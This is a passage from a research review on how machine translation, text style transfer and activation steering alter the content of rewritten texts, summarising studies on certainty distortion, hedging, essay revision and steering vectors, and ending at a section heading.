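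In the refund example, the third translation is the most accurate, but it lost points for fluency because it is formal. A user who writes formal German would find it the closest match to their style. Accuracy can therefore conflict with general fluency without conflicting with a particular person's taste.

The paradox is also a reason to measure added change on the same sources for the styled and plain versions. Otherwise, someone who tested the styled version on easy texts and the plain one on hard texts could wrongly conclude that the style request had made the model more faithful.

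### Fluency and faithfulness in 106 novels

Griebel and Underwood (2026) looked for the conflict in literary translation in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*. They studied 130,486 English paragraphs translated from 106 novels in 16 languages by human translators, Google Translate and TranslateGemma, a small language model trained for translation.

To measure fluency, they trained a classifier to distinguish translated paragraphs from paragraphs of novels originally written in English. They replaced every word with its part of speech so that the classifier could learn only from sentence structure. It was right 76% of the time on books it had not seen. A paragraph's fluency score is 1 minus the classifier's estimated probability that it is a translation. To measure faithfulness, they used COMET-KIWI, which compares a translation directly with its source.

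Across all paragraphs, the rank correlation between the two scores was only −0.037. Longer paragraphs scored lower on both measures, which hid part of the conflict. After controlling for length, the correlation was −0.083. It was strongest in paragraphs of 61 to 100 words, at −0.125. With three other versions of the classifier, the overall correlation ranged from −0.034 to −0.072. The link is therefore consistent but very weak. At −0.083, one ranking accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other.

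| Translations | Correlation after controlling for length |
|---|---|
| Human | −0.078 |
| Google Translate | −0.051 |
| TranslateGemma | +0.013 |

The result for TranslateGemma is consistent with the theorem, because the correlation compares paragraphs translated by one system, and that system may be far below the curve. The way fluency was measured could also explain the result. The English novels date from 1800 to 1930, and Griebel and Underwood note that human translators of old books may imitate older English, while models tend to write modern English. A fluent modern sentence could therefore be scored as less fluent than an old-fashioned one.

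Controlling for length doesn't remove every difference in difficulty either. A paragraph full of puns is harder to translate than a plain one of the same length and may score lower on both measures. Comparing several translations of the same paragraph, as Lim and colleagues did with sentences, would avoid this problem. The collection has at least two human versions of each source paragraph, which should make this possible.

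A more serious problem is that COMET-KIWI may not measure faithfulness when a translation is free. Griebel and Underwood suspect it may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the source's wording and structure. Such translations also tend to sound translated, so the two scores would conflict even if the freer versions preserved every claim.

They checked the metric by translating TranslateGemma's English back into the original language, and the paragraphs that came back closest to the source also had high COMET-KIWI scores. But a word-for-word translation is easier to turn back into the original than a free one, so this check may share the metric's bias. The check also left out the human translations, where the conflict was strongest.

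Other evidence on this kind of metric is mixed. Shayegh and colleagues found that when raters' accuracy and fluency scores put two WMT systems in opposite orders, COMET-KIWI matched the accuracy order 72% of the time, which suggests that it responds mainly to accuracy, at least outside literature. Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, had texts for investors from 33 Japanese companies translated into English. Experts and users gave the highest ratings to a language model that had instructions about purpose, readers and style, but a metric that needs no reference translation scored a conventional translation system higher. The ratings covered more than faithfulness, however, so the metric may still have ranked the systems correctly on that. To find out whether COMET-KIWI measures accuracy in the novels, someone would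 have to check, claim by claim, a sample of the human translations that read like original English but score low on the metric.

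## What changes when a model rewrites a text in another style?

Early systems for text style transfer, built years before chatbots made such rewriting common, often changed the content along with the style. Newer models do too, but in ways that are harder to notice.

### Early systems treated sentiment as a style

A system could learn to change style from pairs of sentences with the same content but different styles, but writers rarely produce such pairs. Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, therefore used a separate collection of text for each style. They assumed that the collections had the same underlying content and differed only in style. This assumption is doubtful for one of their main tasks, changing a text's sentiment, because people who hated a meal report different things about it from people who enjoyed it.

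Another approach deleted the words typical of one style and filled the gaps with wording from the other. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018) includes the review "my husband got a ruben sandwich, he loved it". When asked for a negative version, one system wrote that the sandwich was horrible and another that it was too dry. Both reversed the husband's opinion, and the second also invented a fault.

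Some of the errors in these outputs came from weak systems. Shen and colleagues' system rewrote a caption about a black and white dog running through shallow water as the supposedly humorous "two dogs are playing on a field to win the water". A better model could get the number of dogs right, but changing the sentiment of the sandwich example would still require reversing the husband's opinion.

Troiano and colleagues raise the same doubt about emotion. In one of their examples, a rewrite from fear to joy changed "I was going to knock down a pedestrian with my car" to "I wanted to overturn a pedestrian with my car", turning a near-accident into an intention. They leave open whether changing an emotion can count as style transfer.

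### Attempts to separate style from content

Many early systems were designed to remove a sentence's style before adding a new one. An encoder turned the sentence into a list of numbers, and a second model, the discriminator, predicted from those numbers whether the sentence was positive or negative. Training rewarded the encoder for making the discriminator fail. Once it failed, the numbers were supposed to contain only content, which a decoder could turn back into a sentence in either style.

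*Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) tested whether adversarial training had removed sentiment from the encoder's representation of a text. At the strongest setting, the discriminator used in training identified the sentiment 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A new classifier trained on the same representations identified it 85% of the time. The encoder had learned to fool that discriminator without removing the sentiment.

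Subramanian and colleagues concluded that style transfer doesn't require separating style from content. They built a system that keeps the two together and overwrites the old style as it writes. However, they defined content as anything in the input that doesn't depend on the style label, so the system could change facts that tend to go with the label. When it rewrote a young person's post in the style of someone over 65, "You cheated on me" became "You cheated on America".

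In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) argued for a stricter definition of style transfer, under which the output must be a paraphrase of the input. Changing a text's sentiment fails this test because it changes the meaning. But when two leading systems were used to change only formality, human raters judged fewer than 25% of the outputs to be paraphrases. One was the system by Subramanian and colleagues, so giving up on separating style from content had not solved the problem of preserving content, even for a style change that seems harmless.

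Krishna and colleagues' method first paraphrases a sentence to remove its style. A second model, trained to restore the original sentences from such paraphrases, then adds the wanted style. In human ratings, the method did four to five times as well as earlier systems. However, the second model receives only the paraphrase, so it cannot reliably recover anything the paraphrase lost from the source.

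Part of the reason that such poor systems had looked good was the way researchers combined their scores. Krishna and colleagues invented a useless system that either copied its input or picked a random sentence in the target style. Averaged over many sentences, its style score was decent thanks to the random sentences, and its similarity score was decent thanks to the copies. They proposed multiplying the scores for each of the *n* sentences before averaging:

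*J* = (1/*n*) Σ style(*x*) × similarity(*x*) × fluency(*x*).

A copy has the wrong style and a random sentence has the wrong content, so neither does well. The results for formality, out of 100, were as follows:

| System | Scores averaged first, then combined | Scores combined for each sentence (*J*) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 58.7 | 20.0 |
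| Krishna and colleagues | 76.3 | 45.5 |

Researchers haven't settled how far style and content can be separated (*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, 2025). *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (2026) starts from the intuition that the two are only partly separate in a model's activations.

### Measuring changes in certainty

Today's models rarely turn one dog into two, so researchers have begun to look for subtler changes. Belem and colleagues examined how certain a text sounds. If *c*(*x*) is the certainty of a text *x* on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between a source *x* and its rewrite *y* is

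δ = *c*(*y*) − *c*(*x*).

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" makes δ positive, and the reverse makes it negative. The measure covers only changes in certainty, so a rewrite of the medical note that kept "may" but dropped "in adults under 60" would count as undistorted.

Since nobody can measure *c* directly, Belem and colleagues had the model gpt-5.4-mini compare the certainty of each source and its rewrite, without telling it which was which. Its five possible answers ranged from the first text being clearly more certain to the second being clearly more certain. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the two answers named different texts as more certain.

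They also asked people to judge 240 pairs, and kept the answers of 129 annotators. Agreement among them was low, about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 between a typical annotator and the average of the others. So the judge is at least as good as one person, but one person's verdict on a single pair is unreliable. The rates below are more dependable because each covers hundreds of sentences, though they could all be too high if the judge tends to report differences where there are none.

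Belem and colleagues used 397 single-sentence scientific findings that journalists had reported on and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They picked half of the radiology sentences for containing an expression such as "suggests" or "compatible with". Five models paraphrased every sentence. The models also rewrote the findings as if reporting them in *The New York Times*, and the radiology sentences in simple language for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites with altered certainty, and the added change in percentage points.

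| Model | Findings, paraphrase | Findings, news style | Added change | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients | Added change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | +6.8 | 25.8 | 12.5 | −13.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | +26.7 | 29.1 | 20.1 | −9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | +15.1 | 24.3 | 26.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | +14.6 | 31.1 | 18.2 | −12.9 |
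| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | +5.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | −12.3 |

The news style increased the rate for every model, by an average of 13.7 points. Even so, every model's rate for the plain paraphrase was more than half its rate for the news style.

Claude and Gemini had the highest news rates and used the conventions of science journalism, with openings such as "Researchers have" and verbs such as "discovered". gpt-5.4-nano mostly kept the scientists' "We find" and their verbs. A comparison of texts of matched length found that shorter outputs explain only part of the effect.

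### A news style mostly adds certainty

Rewriting can make a text sound more or less certain than its source. When the models paraphrased the findings, an average of 26.7% of the outputs sounded more certain and about 24% sounded less certain. In the news style, 39.7% sounded more certain and about 25% sounded less certain, so nearly all of the added change was towards greater certainty.

Not every model strengthened claims more often than it weakened them. Across both tasks with the findings, gpt-5.4-nano and Llama did both about equally often, while the other three strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. With the radiology sentences, Llama weakened claims more often, and the other four strengthened them more often.

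The models were most likely to change how certain a finding sounded when the source was uncertain. All the models except gpt-5.4-nano made 50% to 75% of the least certain findings sound more certain, but made only 20% to 50% of the most certain findings sound less certain.

Journalists also alter certainty, but apparently less often. By the same judge's count, human-written news sentences differed in certainty from the findings in 23.9% of cases. Belem and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, and they used only news sentences that closely matched the findings, which probably lowers the human rate. Still, the figure suggests that writers can use a news style without changing certainty as often as the models did.

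All these figures describe a genre and not one user's preference, which may be much milder or concern only the length of sentences.

The cause is unclear. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they treat as true. They asked the models about each finding, compared the answers with the direction of the change, and found no meaningful link. The models may instead have learned the conventions of each genre from their training texts, or learned to sound decisive because human raters prefer it.

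Larger models altered certainty less often in only some model families. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 55.7% of its news rewrites, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the full-size gpt-5.4 (46.1%) did no better than gpt-5.4-nano. The researchers did not have the larger models paraphrase the findings plainly, so we can't tell how much the news style contributed to these rates. Extra instructions to preserve meaning and certainty lowered the rates for the five original models, but only to around 40%.

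For whole abstracts, the judge had to match each claim to its counterpart before comparing them. Between 15% and 25% of matched claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These results are less reliable because nobody has checked the matching against human judgements.

### Rewriting the same text again

People often ask a model to revise its own output, sometimes several times. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase its previous paraphrase, up to five times. They compared every version with the original source.

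Most of the change in the scientific findings happened in the first paraphrase, but the radiology sentences kept becoming more certain in later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly changed. The radiology sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the findings, so the models had more to remove in later rounds. This may explain the difference, but the experiment can't confirm it.

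No one asked for a style in these repeated paraphrases. When a user repeatedly asks for small changes in tone, a fair baseline is the same number of plain paraphrases. Comparing five styled revisions with one plain paraphrase would make the effect of repetition look like an effect of style.

### A cautious style can make exact claims vague

Users who prefer careful prose can have the opposite problem. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), Wu, Ho and colleagues had the model gpt-oss-120b rewrite claims from scientific papers. They asked it to correct the grammar, improve the fluency, match a conference's style, sound more convincing to reviewers or adopt a more cautious tone. In every prompt, they also told it to preserve the meaning.

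In one claim, 46.6% of a study's participants had finished primary school and 13% were smokers. The cautious version changed these figures to "approximately 46.6%" and "roughly 13%", although the source didn't hedge either figure. Wu and colleagues call this a common failure, as when "30%" becomes "roughly 30%". It makes a claim less precise and harder to disprove, since "roughly 30%" is still true if the real figure is 31%.

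Other models also accepted vaguer claims more often. Wu and colleagues gave 11 models each claim along with a table or figure that contradicted it, and recorded how often they accepted the claim. On average, the cautious rewrites raised this rate by 5.9 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for grammar correction. With grammar correction as the plain rewrite, the cautious tone added about 5 points. The effect remained when the researchers removed rewrites that put a hedge such as "roughly" before a number or comparison, so these hedges were not the only cause. The shifts were usually too small to change a model's final verdict.

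Four members of the research team judged whether the rewrites meant the same as the originals. They accepted 81.8% of the 282 rewrites they checked, but only 74.5% of those meant to convince reviewers. They agreed that most rewrites were faithful, but often disagreed about which ones were not. They did not rate the grammar corrections, so their figures can't show how many of the changes in meaning came from the requested tone.

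As with the critical style, the request partly explains the result, since Wu and colleagues asked for "more measured and conservative" claims. But in the example about smokers, the model applied that caution to numbers that did not need it.

### Whose opinion does an AI-written essay express?

The studies discussed so far compared single sentences, where a lost hedge is fairly easy to find. Abdulhai and colleagues studied whole essays. In their first experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. There was no source text, so they examined whether an essay still expressed its writer's own opinion.

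Of the 55 people with access to the model, 28 generated little or none of their text with it, including 12 who refused to use it for writing at all. The other 27 relied on it heavily. By an LLM judge's ratings, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms among these heavy users than among people who wrote alone. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the other group.

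The model may have made the essays more neutral, but only access to it was randomly assigned, and people chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, though the light users would probably make any effect look smaller.

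### Revising 86 student essays

In a second experiment, which did have source texts, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had revised it. Three models (gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model) received the same first drafts and comments, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to making minimal edits or correcting only the grammar.

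Some revisions changed what students had argued. One student listed four objections to self-driving cars, acknowledged that "both sides make valid points" and ultimately supported the cars. When asked for a general revision, gpt-5-mini kept the conclusion but attributed it to "a careful assessment" and replaced the objections with a remark that the technology is imperfect. In the grammar-only edit described earlier, Claude deleted "perhaps" and reversed a student's reason.

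The models changed more than wording, even when told to make minimal edits. They used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives, while the students revising their own essays typically changed such figures by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models also used more positive and negative emotional words.

The grammar-only results are harder to interpret because the expert's comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording. A model told to leave the content alone also received comments that might suggest changing it. The comments can't explain all the changes, since the shifts in emotional wording were larger without them.

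In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) studied similar revisions, including some of the same essays, by older and mostly smaller models. These models usually shortened the texts, by roughly 5% to 37%, and often merged sentences. But they lengthened very short arguments by about 40%, apparently to add detail. The same request to improve an argument can therefore lead to omissions in one text and additions in another.

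The two studies found different shifts in tone. Huber and Niklaus found that English texts became more negative, according to a sentiment classifier. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words from a list and found that positive words increased more than negative ones. Neither method identifies what the words are about, so added enthusiasm for public transport could count the same as added enthusiasm for self-driving cars.

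### The same measure, two opposite conclusions

Abdulhai and colleagues compared embeddings of the drafts and revisions to show that the essays' meaning had changed in general. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even with minimal and grammar-only edits.

In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen used the same embedding model, MiniLM, to argue nearly the opposite, that rewriting 300 personal stories had changed their form and not their content. The stories and their rewrites had an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model that rewrote them, while random pairs of texts scored 0.22.

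Neither conclusion follows from the embeddings alone, because an embedding reflects style as well as meaning. A formal rewrite could shift an essay's embedding without changing a claim, while deleting a "perhaps" might barely shift it. Comparison with random pairs is also a weak test, since two stories about different events will be less alike than two versions of one story. The embeddings do show that the models rewrote the essays more heavily than the students did. The clearest evidence that the essays' meaning changed comes from individual examples, which don't show how common such changes are.

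### How the narrator's stance shifts

Van Nuenen's own results suggest that rewriting changed more than the stories' form. He had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each story under three instructions: improve it, improve it while preserving the author's voice, or simply rewrite it. He then counted words and phrases that indicate how narrators relate to their experience.

When asked to improve a story, the models on average shifted the narrator from living through the events to reflecting on them afterwards. They used fewer clauses describing action and perception, such as "I walked" or "I saw", and more phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back" or "I now realize". They also used words such as "because" less often and abstract nouns such as "situation" more often. These changes in wording were moderate, between 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations.

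Some of these shifts change only how a story is told. "I walked home" and "the walk home" can report the same event. But if a model adds "I now realize" to a story by someone who is still confused, it changes the content by giving the narrator an understanding they may not have. Counting phrases can't distinguish the two cases, so van Nuenen's figures don't measure how many stories misrepresent their narrators.

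The simple rewrites also serve as a baseline for a test close to personalization, in which the requested style is the author's own voice. Across the 13 style markers, the average change was 1.16 standard deviations in the simple rewrites and 0.76 when the models had to preserve the voice. A style request can therefore keep a text closer to its source, at least in manner, if it asks for the source's own style. Asking the models to preserve the voice also nearly eliminated the drop in action clauses, although phrases of hindsight still increased.

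In one of the stories, about a break-up, the author writes that the couple parted by phone, "agreeing that we have a reoccurring issue" that they aren't mature enough to solve. In GPT-5.4's improved version, they parted "because we both knew there was a recurring issue". The new version keeps the mutual decision, the phone call, the heartbreak and the author's doubt about whether they parted on good terms. But it states that the issue caused the break-up, which the author had only implied, and it describes the issue in the past tense instead of the present.

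## What does steering a model's internal activations toward a style do to content?

Activation steering derives a style from the difference between example texts and contrasting texts, so the model can't misapply a style word such as "confident". But the two sets of texts can also differ in ways other than style, and steering adds those differences too.

### How steering works

At each layer, a model has a list of activations for every token, often thousands of numbers long. Steering takes three steps:

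1. Run the model on texts in the wanted style and average the activations at a chosen layer. Call the average *a*⁺.
2. Run the model on contrasting texts, average those activations to get *a*⁻, and subtract to get the style vector: *v* = *a*⁺ − *a*⁻.
3. While the model writes, replace the activations *h* at that layer with *h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

The steering strength α sets how strongly the vector pushes the model toward the style. At zero the model writes as usual, and a negative value pushes it away from the style. Strengths from different studies are not comparable, because the effect also depends on the vector's length and the number of layers steered.

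Suppose activations had only two numbers, one for informality and one for football. A user's emails average (0.9, 0.8) and other people's emails average (0.2, 0.1), so the style vector is the difference, (0.7, 0.7). If the activations for the medical note are (0.1, 0), steering at a strength of 1 changes them to (0.8, 0.7). The note becomes informal, but the model also becomes more likely to mention football. If the contrasting texts were neutral versions of the user's own emails, they might average (0.2, 0.7). The vector would then be (0.7, 0.1), with most of the football component canceled out. Real models spread such features over many numbers, so a developer can't remove football by deleting one number.

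### Paired texts cancel much of the topic

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, built vectors from pairs. Their method, StyleVector, takes each past request *x*ᵢ and the text *y*ᵢ that the user wrote for it, and has a general model (usually gpt-3.5-turbo) write a generic answer *ŷ*ᵢ to the same request. With *n* such pairs, the user's vector is

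*v* = (1/*n*) Σ [*h*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *h*(*x*ᵢ, *ŷ*ᵢ)],

where *h* is the activation at the last token of the request and answer joined together.

The two texts in a pair answer the same request, so they tend to share a topic, but they may contain different facts. Given the subject line "Saturday", the user might write about a football match, while the general model invents a barbecue. The subtraction would then leave some information about football in the vector. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not separate style from content as well as possible. The generic answers also come from gpt-3.5-turbo, so the vector may partly capture how people differ from that model instead of how this user differs from other people.

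In one of their examples, the steered model, Llama 2 7B, wrote the headline "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents" for an article about keeping teenagers safe online. The parts of the user's old headlines that best matched the vector included the colon, "for" and part of "Tips", which are plausible marks of style. However, the old headlines shown are all about children, so a vector that also captured the user's topic could have produced much the same headline.

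Their main scores can't settle this either, because they measure how many words the output shares with what the user wrote. Steering raised one such score, ROUGE-L, from 0.251 to 0.283 for paraphrased tweets, but only from 0.2056 to 0.2060 for scientific abstracts. An output can share more words with the user's text because it has the user's style, favourite subjects or both.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that the contrasting texts matter. They tested a vector made from the average activation over a user's past texts, with nothing subtracted. When they used it to steer Llama 3 8B in writing titles for scientific papers, ROUGE-L fell from 0.388 without steering to 0.362. StyleVector, which does subtract a contrast, reached 0.394. The subtraction probably removed material that had little to do with the user's style.

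Chen and colleagues also changed the past texts so that the two sides of the contrast matched less closely in topic and length. Ordinary vectors lost more performance than those built with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many narrower features. This suggests that ordinary vectors do pick up some information about topic and length. But they didn't count claims, and their LLM judge gave credit for selecting and emphasizing content as the user would. That makes sense for a new review, but in a summary it could reward unfaithfulness.

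### Unpaired texts can bring their subjects with them

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, used unpaired texts. They took 53,994 Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion and grouped them into joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise, disgust and neutral. For a target emotion *t* and *s* contrasting categories *c*₁ to *c*ₛ, the vector at each layer is

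*v*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) − (1/*s*) Σ *a*(*c*ⱼ),

where *a* is the average activation over the comments in a category.

Averaging over many comments cancels topics that turn up equally often in every category, but not topics that go with the emotion. If frightened people write about illness more often than joyful people do, for example, the vector for fear would partly represent illness. Small categories are a further risk, because a few comments on one subject have more influence on the average. The collection had 19,440 comments for joy but only 814 for fear.

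A developer could reduce the problem by having a model rewrite each fearful comment calmly. The illness would then appear on both sides of the subtraction, but only if the rewrite kept the content. Rewriting often changes content, and those changes can end up in the vector.

### Splitting an author's style into seven aspects

In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) used such paraphrases to rewrite texts in a particular author's style, a task close to style personalization. They split style into seven aspects: tone, vocabulary, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface features such as capital letters. For each aspect, the model wrote four versions of the author's sample with that aspect reversed, for instance by making long sentences short. They then subtracted the average activation of these versions from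 that of the sample to get a vector for the aspect.

The pairs share more content than StyleVector's, since one text is a paraphrase of the other. But some of the paraphrases could change the sample's meaning. The prompt for tone only called for the exact opposite tone, while the prompts for the other six aspects included an instruction to keep the meaning. Turning an angry complaint into a calm one can change the attitude the writer expresses.

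Tran and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check 200 paraphrases for each of six aspects of style. The intended aspect changed the most in 98.5% of the paraphrases meant to change vocabulary and 93.5% of those meant to change tone, but in only 50.5% for figurative language and 25.5% for structure. It is hard to reorganize a text without also changing its sentences and tone. GPT-4.1 scored only style, so these figures don't show how often the content changed.

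The vectors for different aspects turned out to have a large component in common. After the researchers removed it, 60% of the pairs of aspects pointed in partly opposite directions. These remainders made up an average of 63% of each vector's length, so they were not minor. If one remainder is +1 in some position and another is −1, averaging them gives zero and loses both. Tran and colleagues therefore combined the vectors *v*ₖ with weights:

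*v* = Σ (*R*ₖ + *A*ₖ) ⊙ *v*ₖ.

*R*ₖ is larger in positions where aspect *k* has large values relative to the other aspects. *A*ₖ is larger when aspect *k*'s vector agrees with the other aspects' vectors. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying position by position.

The remainders seem to contain style. Steering with the common component alone gave a style score of 0.267. The score fell to 0.153 when the researchers reversed the remainders and rose to 0.359 when they amplified them. The common component may reflect the author's style, but Tran and colleagues note that it could partly reflect the model that wrote the paraphrases.

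The amount of meaning kept also varied by aspect. Tone gave the lowest similarity to the source (0.665) and structure the highest (0.750), which fits the concern about the tone prompt. A vector that didn't separate aspects kept more of the meaning (0.799) but barely matched the style (0.055). The final method combines figurative language, tone, perspective and structure. These match authors' styles best, but they include the three aspects that the paraphrases isolated least well.

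### How much of the source survives

Tran and colleagues compared their method with prompts, TinyStyler (a small model trained to imitate authors) and another kind of steering. The table gives the similarity between the embeddings of the source and output, and the length of the output relative to the source. Every method except TinyStyler used Qwen3 4B.

| Method | Reddit comments | Tweets | Longer posts |
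|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the author's sample | 0.607 (14.3×) | 0.660 (4.4×) | 0.649 (1.5×) |
| Prompt with a description of the author's register | 0.796 (25.6×) | 0.795 (3.5×) | 0.926 (1.3×) |
| One steering vector for the whole style | 0.770 (1.6×) | 0.707 (1.2×) | 0.836 (1.0×) |
| Combined vector for four aspects | 0.821 (1.3×) | 0.748 (1.2×) | 0.863 (1.0×) |
| TinyStyler | 0.735 (4.4×) | 0.746 (2.3×) | 0.703 (0.3×) |

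The combined vector had the highest similarity only for Reddit comments. For tweets and longer posts, describing the author's register in words gave higher similarity. Results also varied by model. With Llama 3.2 3B, the combined vector's similarity for tweets was 0.551, compared with 0.704 for the single vector.

The output lengths make these similarity scores less reassuring. TinyStyler expanded comments to an average of 25 times their original length, though a few very short comments can inflate this average. A comment expanded that much almost certainly contains new material, yet the similarity score was 0.796. TinyStyler cut the longer posts to about a third of their length, which must usually mean leaving things out, yet their similarity was close to that of the comments. Longer outputs also provide more evidence of the author's style for a style metric to measure, so TinyStyler's high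 style scores on short texts are hard to compare with those of steering, which kept the length about the same.

Some methods ranked differently on an entailment test. The combined vector scored higher than the register description on tweets (0.841 against 0.760) but lower on longer posts (0.521 against 0.585). So the steered posts stayed on topic more reliably than they preserved every claim, although entailment tests can also be too strict with long texts.

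Steering was clearly better than prompting at keeping the content of the author's sample out of the output. When a simple prompt included the author's sample and asked Llama to imitate it, Llama largely copied the sample instead of rewriting the source. Its output had a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.591 with the sample and a similarity of only 0.293 to the source. The simple prompt's style scores were among the highest in the study because the copied sentences were already in the author's style. Steering with the combined vector reduced overlap with the sample to 0.039.

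GPT-4.1 preferred the steered rewrites to TinyStyler's in 71% to 94% of comparisons without ties, depending on the dataset, but the researchers had told it to consider only writing style. Their printed examples show that such a preference can overlook lost content. One comment says that the footballer Verratti is practically untouchable, that he signs a contract extension "every year or so", and that his club wouldn't sell him even for €100m. The steered version, mostly in capitals, keeps the extension and the price but omits how often he signs. Another comment argues that Rooney isn't for sale because his manager, Mourinho, still sees an important role for him. The rewrite drops this evidence and turns the argument into mockery ("no u r soooo wrong lol"). These few social media examples don't show how often steering causes such losses.

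### Finding a strength for each input

A steering strength that barely changes one text can garble another. Tran and colleagues measured the trade-off on Reddit comments with Llama 3.2 3B. The row for zero strength shows the model without steering, which is the closest the study comes to a plain rewrite.

| Strength | Match to the style | Similarity to the source | Entailment | Word overlap with the source |
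|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.196 | 0.807 | 0.724 | 0.591 |
| 0.3 | 0.170 | 0.910 | 0.901 | 0.759 |
| 0.4 | 0.307 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.729 |
| 0.5 | 0.409 | 0.761 | 0.704 | 0.612 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.689 | 0.617 | 0.515 |
| 0.9 | 0.311 | 0.296 | 0.348 | 0.139 |
| Chosen for each input | 0.480 | 0.694 | 0.643 | 0.398 |

Up to a strength of 0.4, steered outputs scored higher than unsteered ones on both style and how well they kept the source's meaning. They also reused more of the source's wording, which may explain the higher meaning scores, since reusing wording usually keeps claims intact. From 0.5 upwards, the meaning score fell below the unsteered level. Beyond 0.5, stronger steering lowered the style score as well.

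To choose a strength for each input, Tran and colleagues search for the α that gives the highest value of

*J*(α) = α|*y*| / (1 + *P*),

where |*y*| is the length of the output and *P* is a penalty that grows as the steered model's predictions move away from its usual ones. The search rejects outputs that repeat themselves or break off. It starts from a strength that worked for earlier inputs, moves up until the text degenerates, and then steps back.

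The search matched the style better than any fixed steering strength, and its output was about as similar to the source as output at a fixed strength of 0.6. But it scored lower than the unsteered model on all three measures of meaning. With Qwen3 4B, the search improved both style match and similarity to the source compared with a fixed strength of 0.5.

*J* does not compare the output with the source. The penalty may protect some content indirectly, since the model's usual predictions depend on the source it is rewriting. But a fluent output that leaves out the two trials in the medical note could still receive a high value. *J* also increases with strength and length in themselves. A search meant to protect content would need a term for changed claims.

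### People can recognize a steered emotion without checking the facts

Diallo and colleagues had people rate steered texts, which few studies of steering had done. They used 19 prompts and steered a variant of Llama 3 8B toward each of six emotions at strengths from 0 to 0.35, then collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people. The participants rated how strongly each text expressed the six emotions and how comprehensible it was, on scales from 0 to 7. They did not rate whether a text agreed with a source.

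Steering worked for every emotion except surprise. The average rating for disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the highest strength, and the rating for fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80. Texts stayed about as comprehensible as before up to a strength of around 0.15, but most of the emotional effect appeared at higher strengths. At 0.15, the average disgust rating was only 1.98. By 0.35, the comprehensibility of the disgust texts had fallen from 5.83 to 2.77.

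Steering toward one emotion also raised ratings of others. Steering toward anger at 0.35, for example, raised ratings of disgust from 0.70 to 2.68. A user who wanted an indignant tone might therefore get text that also makes the author seem disgusted by the subject.

Comprehensibility ratings don't measure whether a text is faithful to its source. For example, one prompt asked for a summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, and participants could rate a summary as clear and frightening even if it left out the ending.

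Examples from Diallo and colleagues suggest that steering a model toward an emotion changes the facts it describes, although they compare style to a filter that leaves the facts the same. Asked to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about a father with an office job, a mother shopping for fresh food and an evening of television. Steered toward anger, it described children who wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones, and a mother without a washing machine. Steered toward sadness, it described a father working long hours in a factory for little pay. Steered toward joy, it left out work and school and described the family going out to have fun.

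None of these answers is unfaithful, because the prompt didn't provide a source. The model had to invent a family, and poverty is a reasonable choice for a sad story. A second unsteered answer might have differed in some details too. But if the prompt had contained a real family's diary, changing the father's job to make the day sadder would have been a serious error. The same vector may distort content less when a source supplies the facts. To find out, researchers would have to compare steered and unsteered rewrites of such a diary, claim by claim.

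### When steering makes a model lose the question

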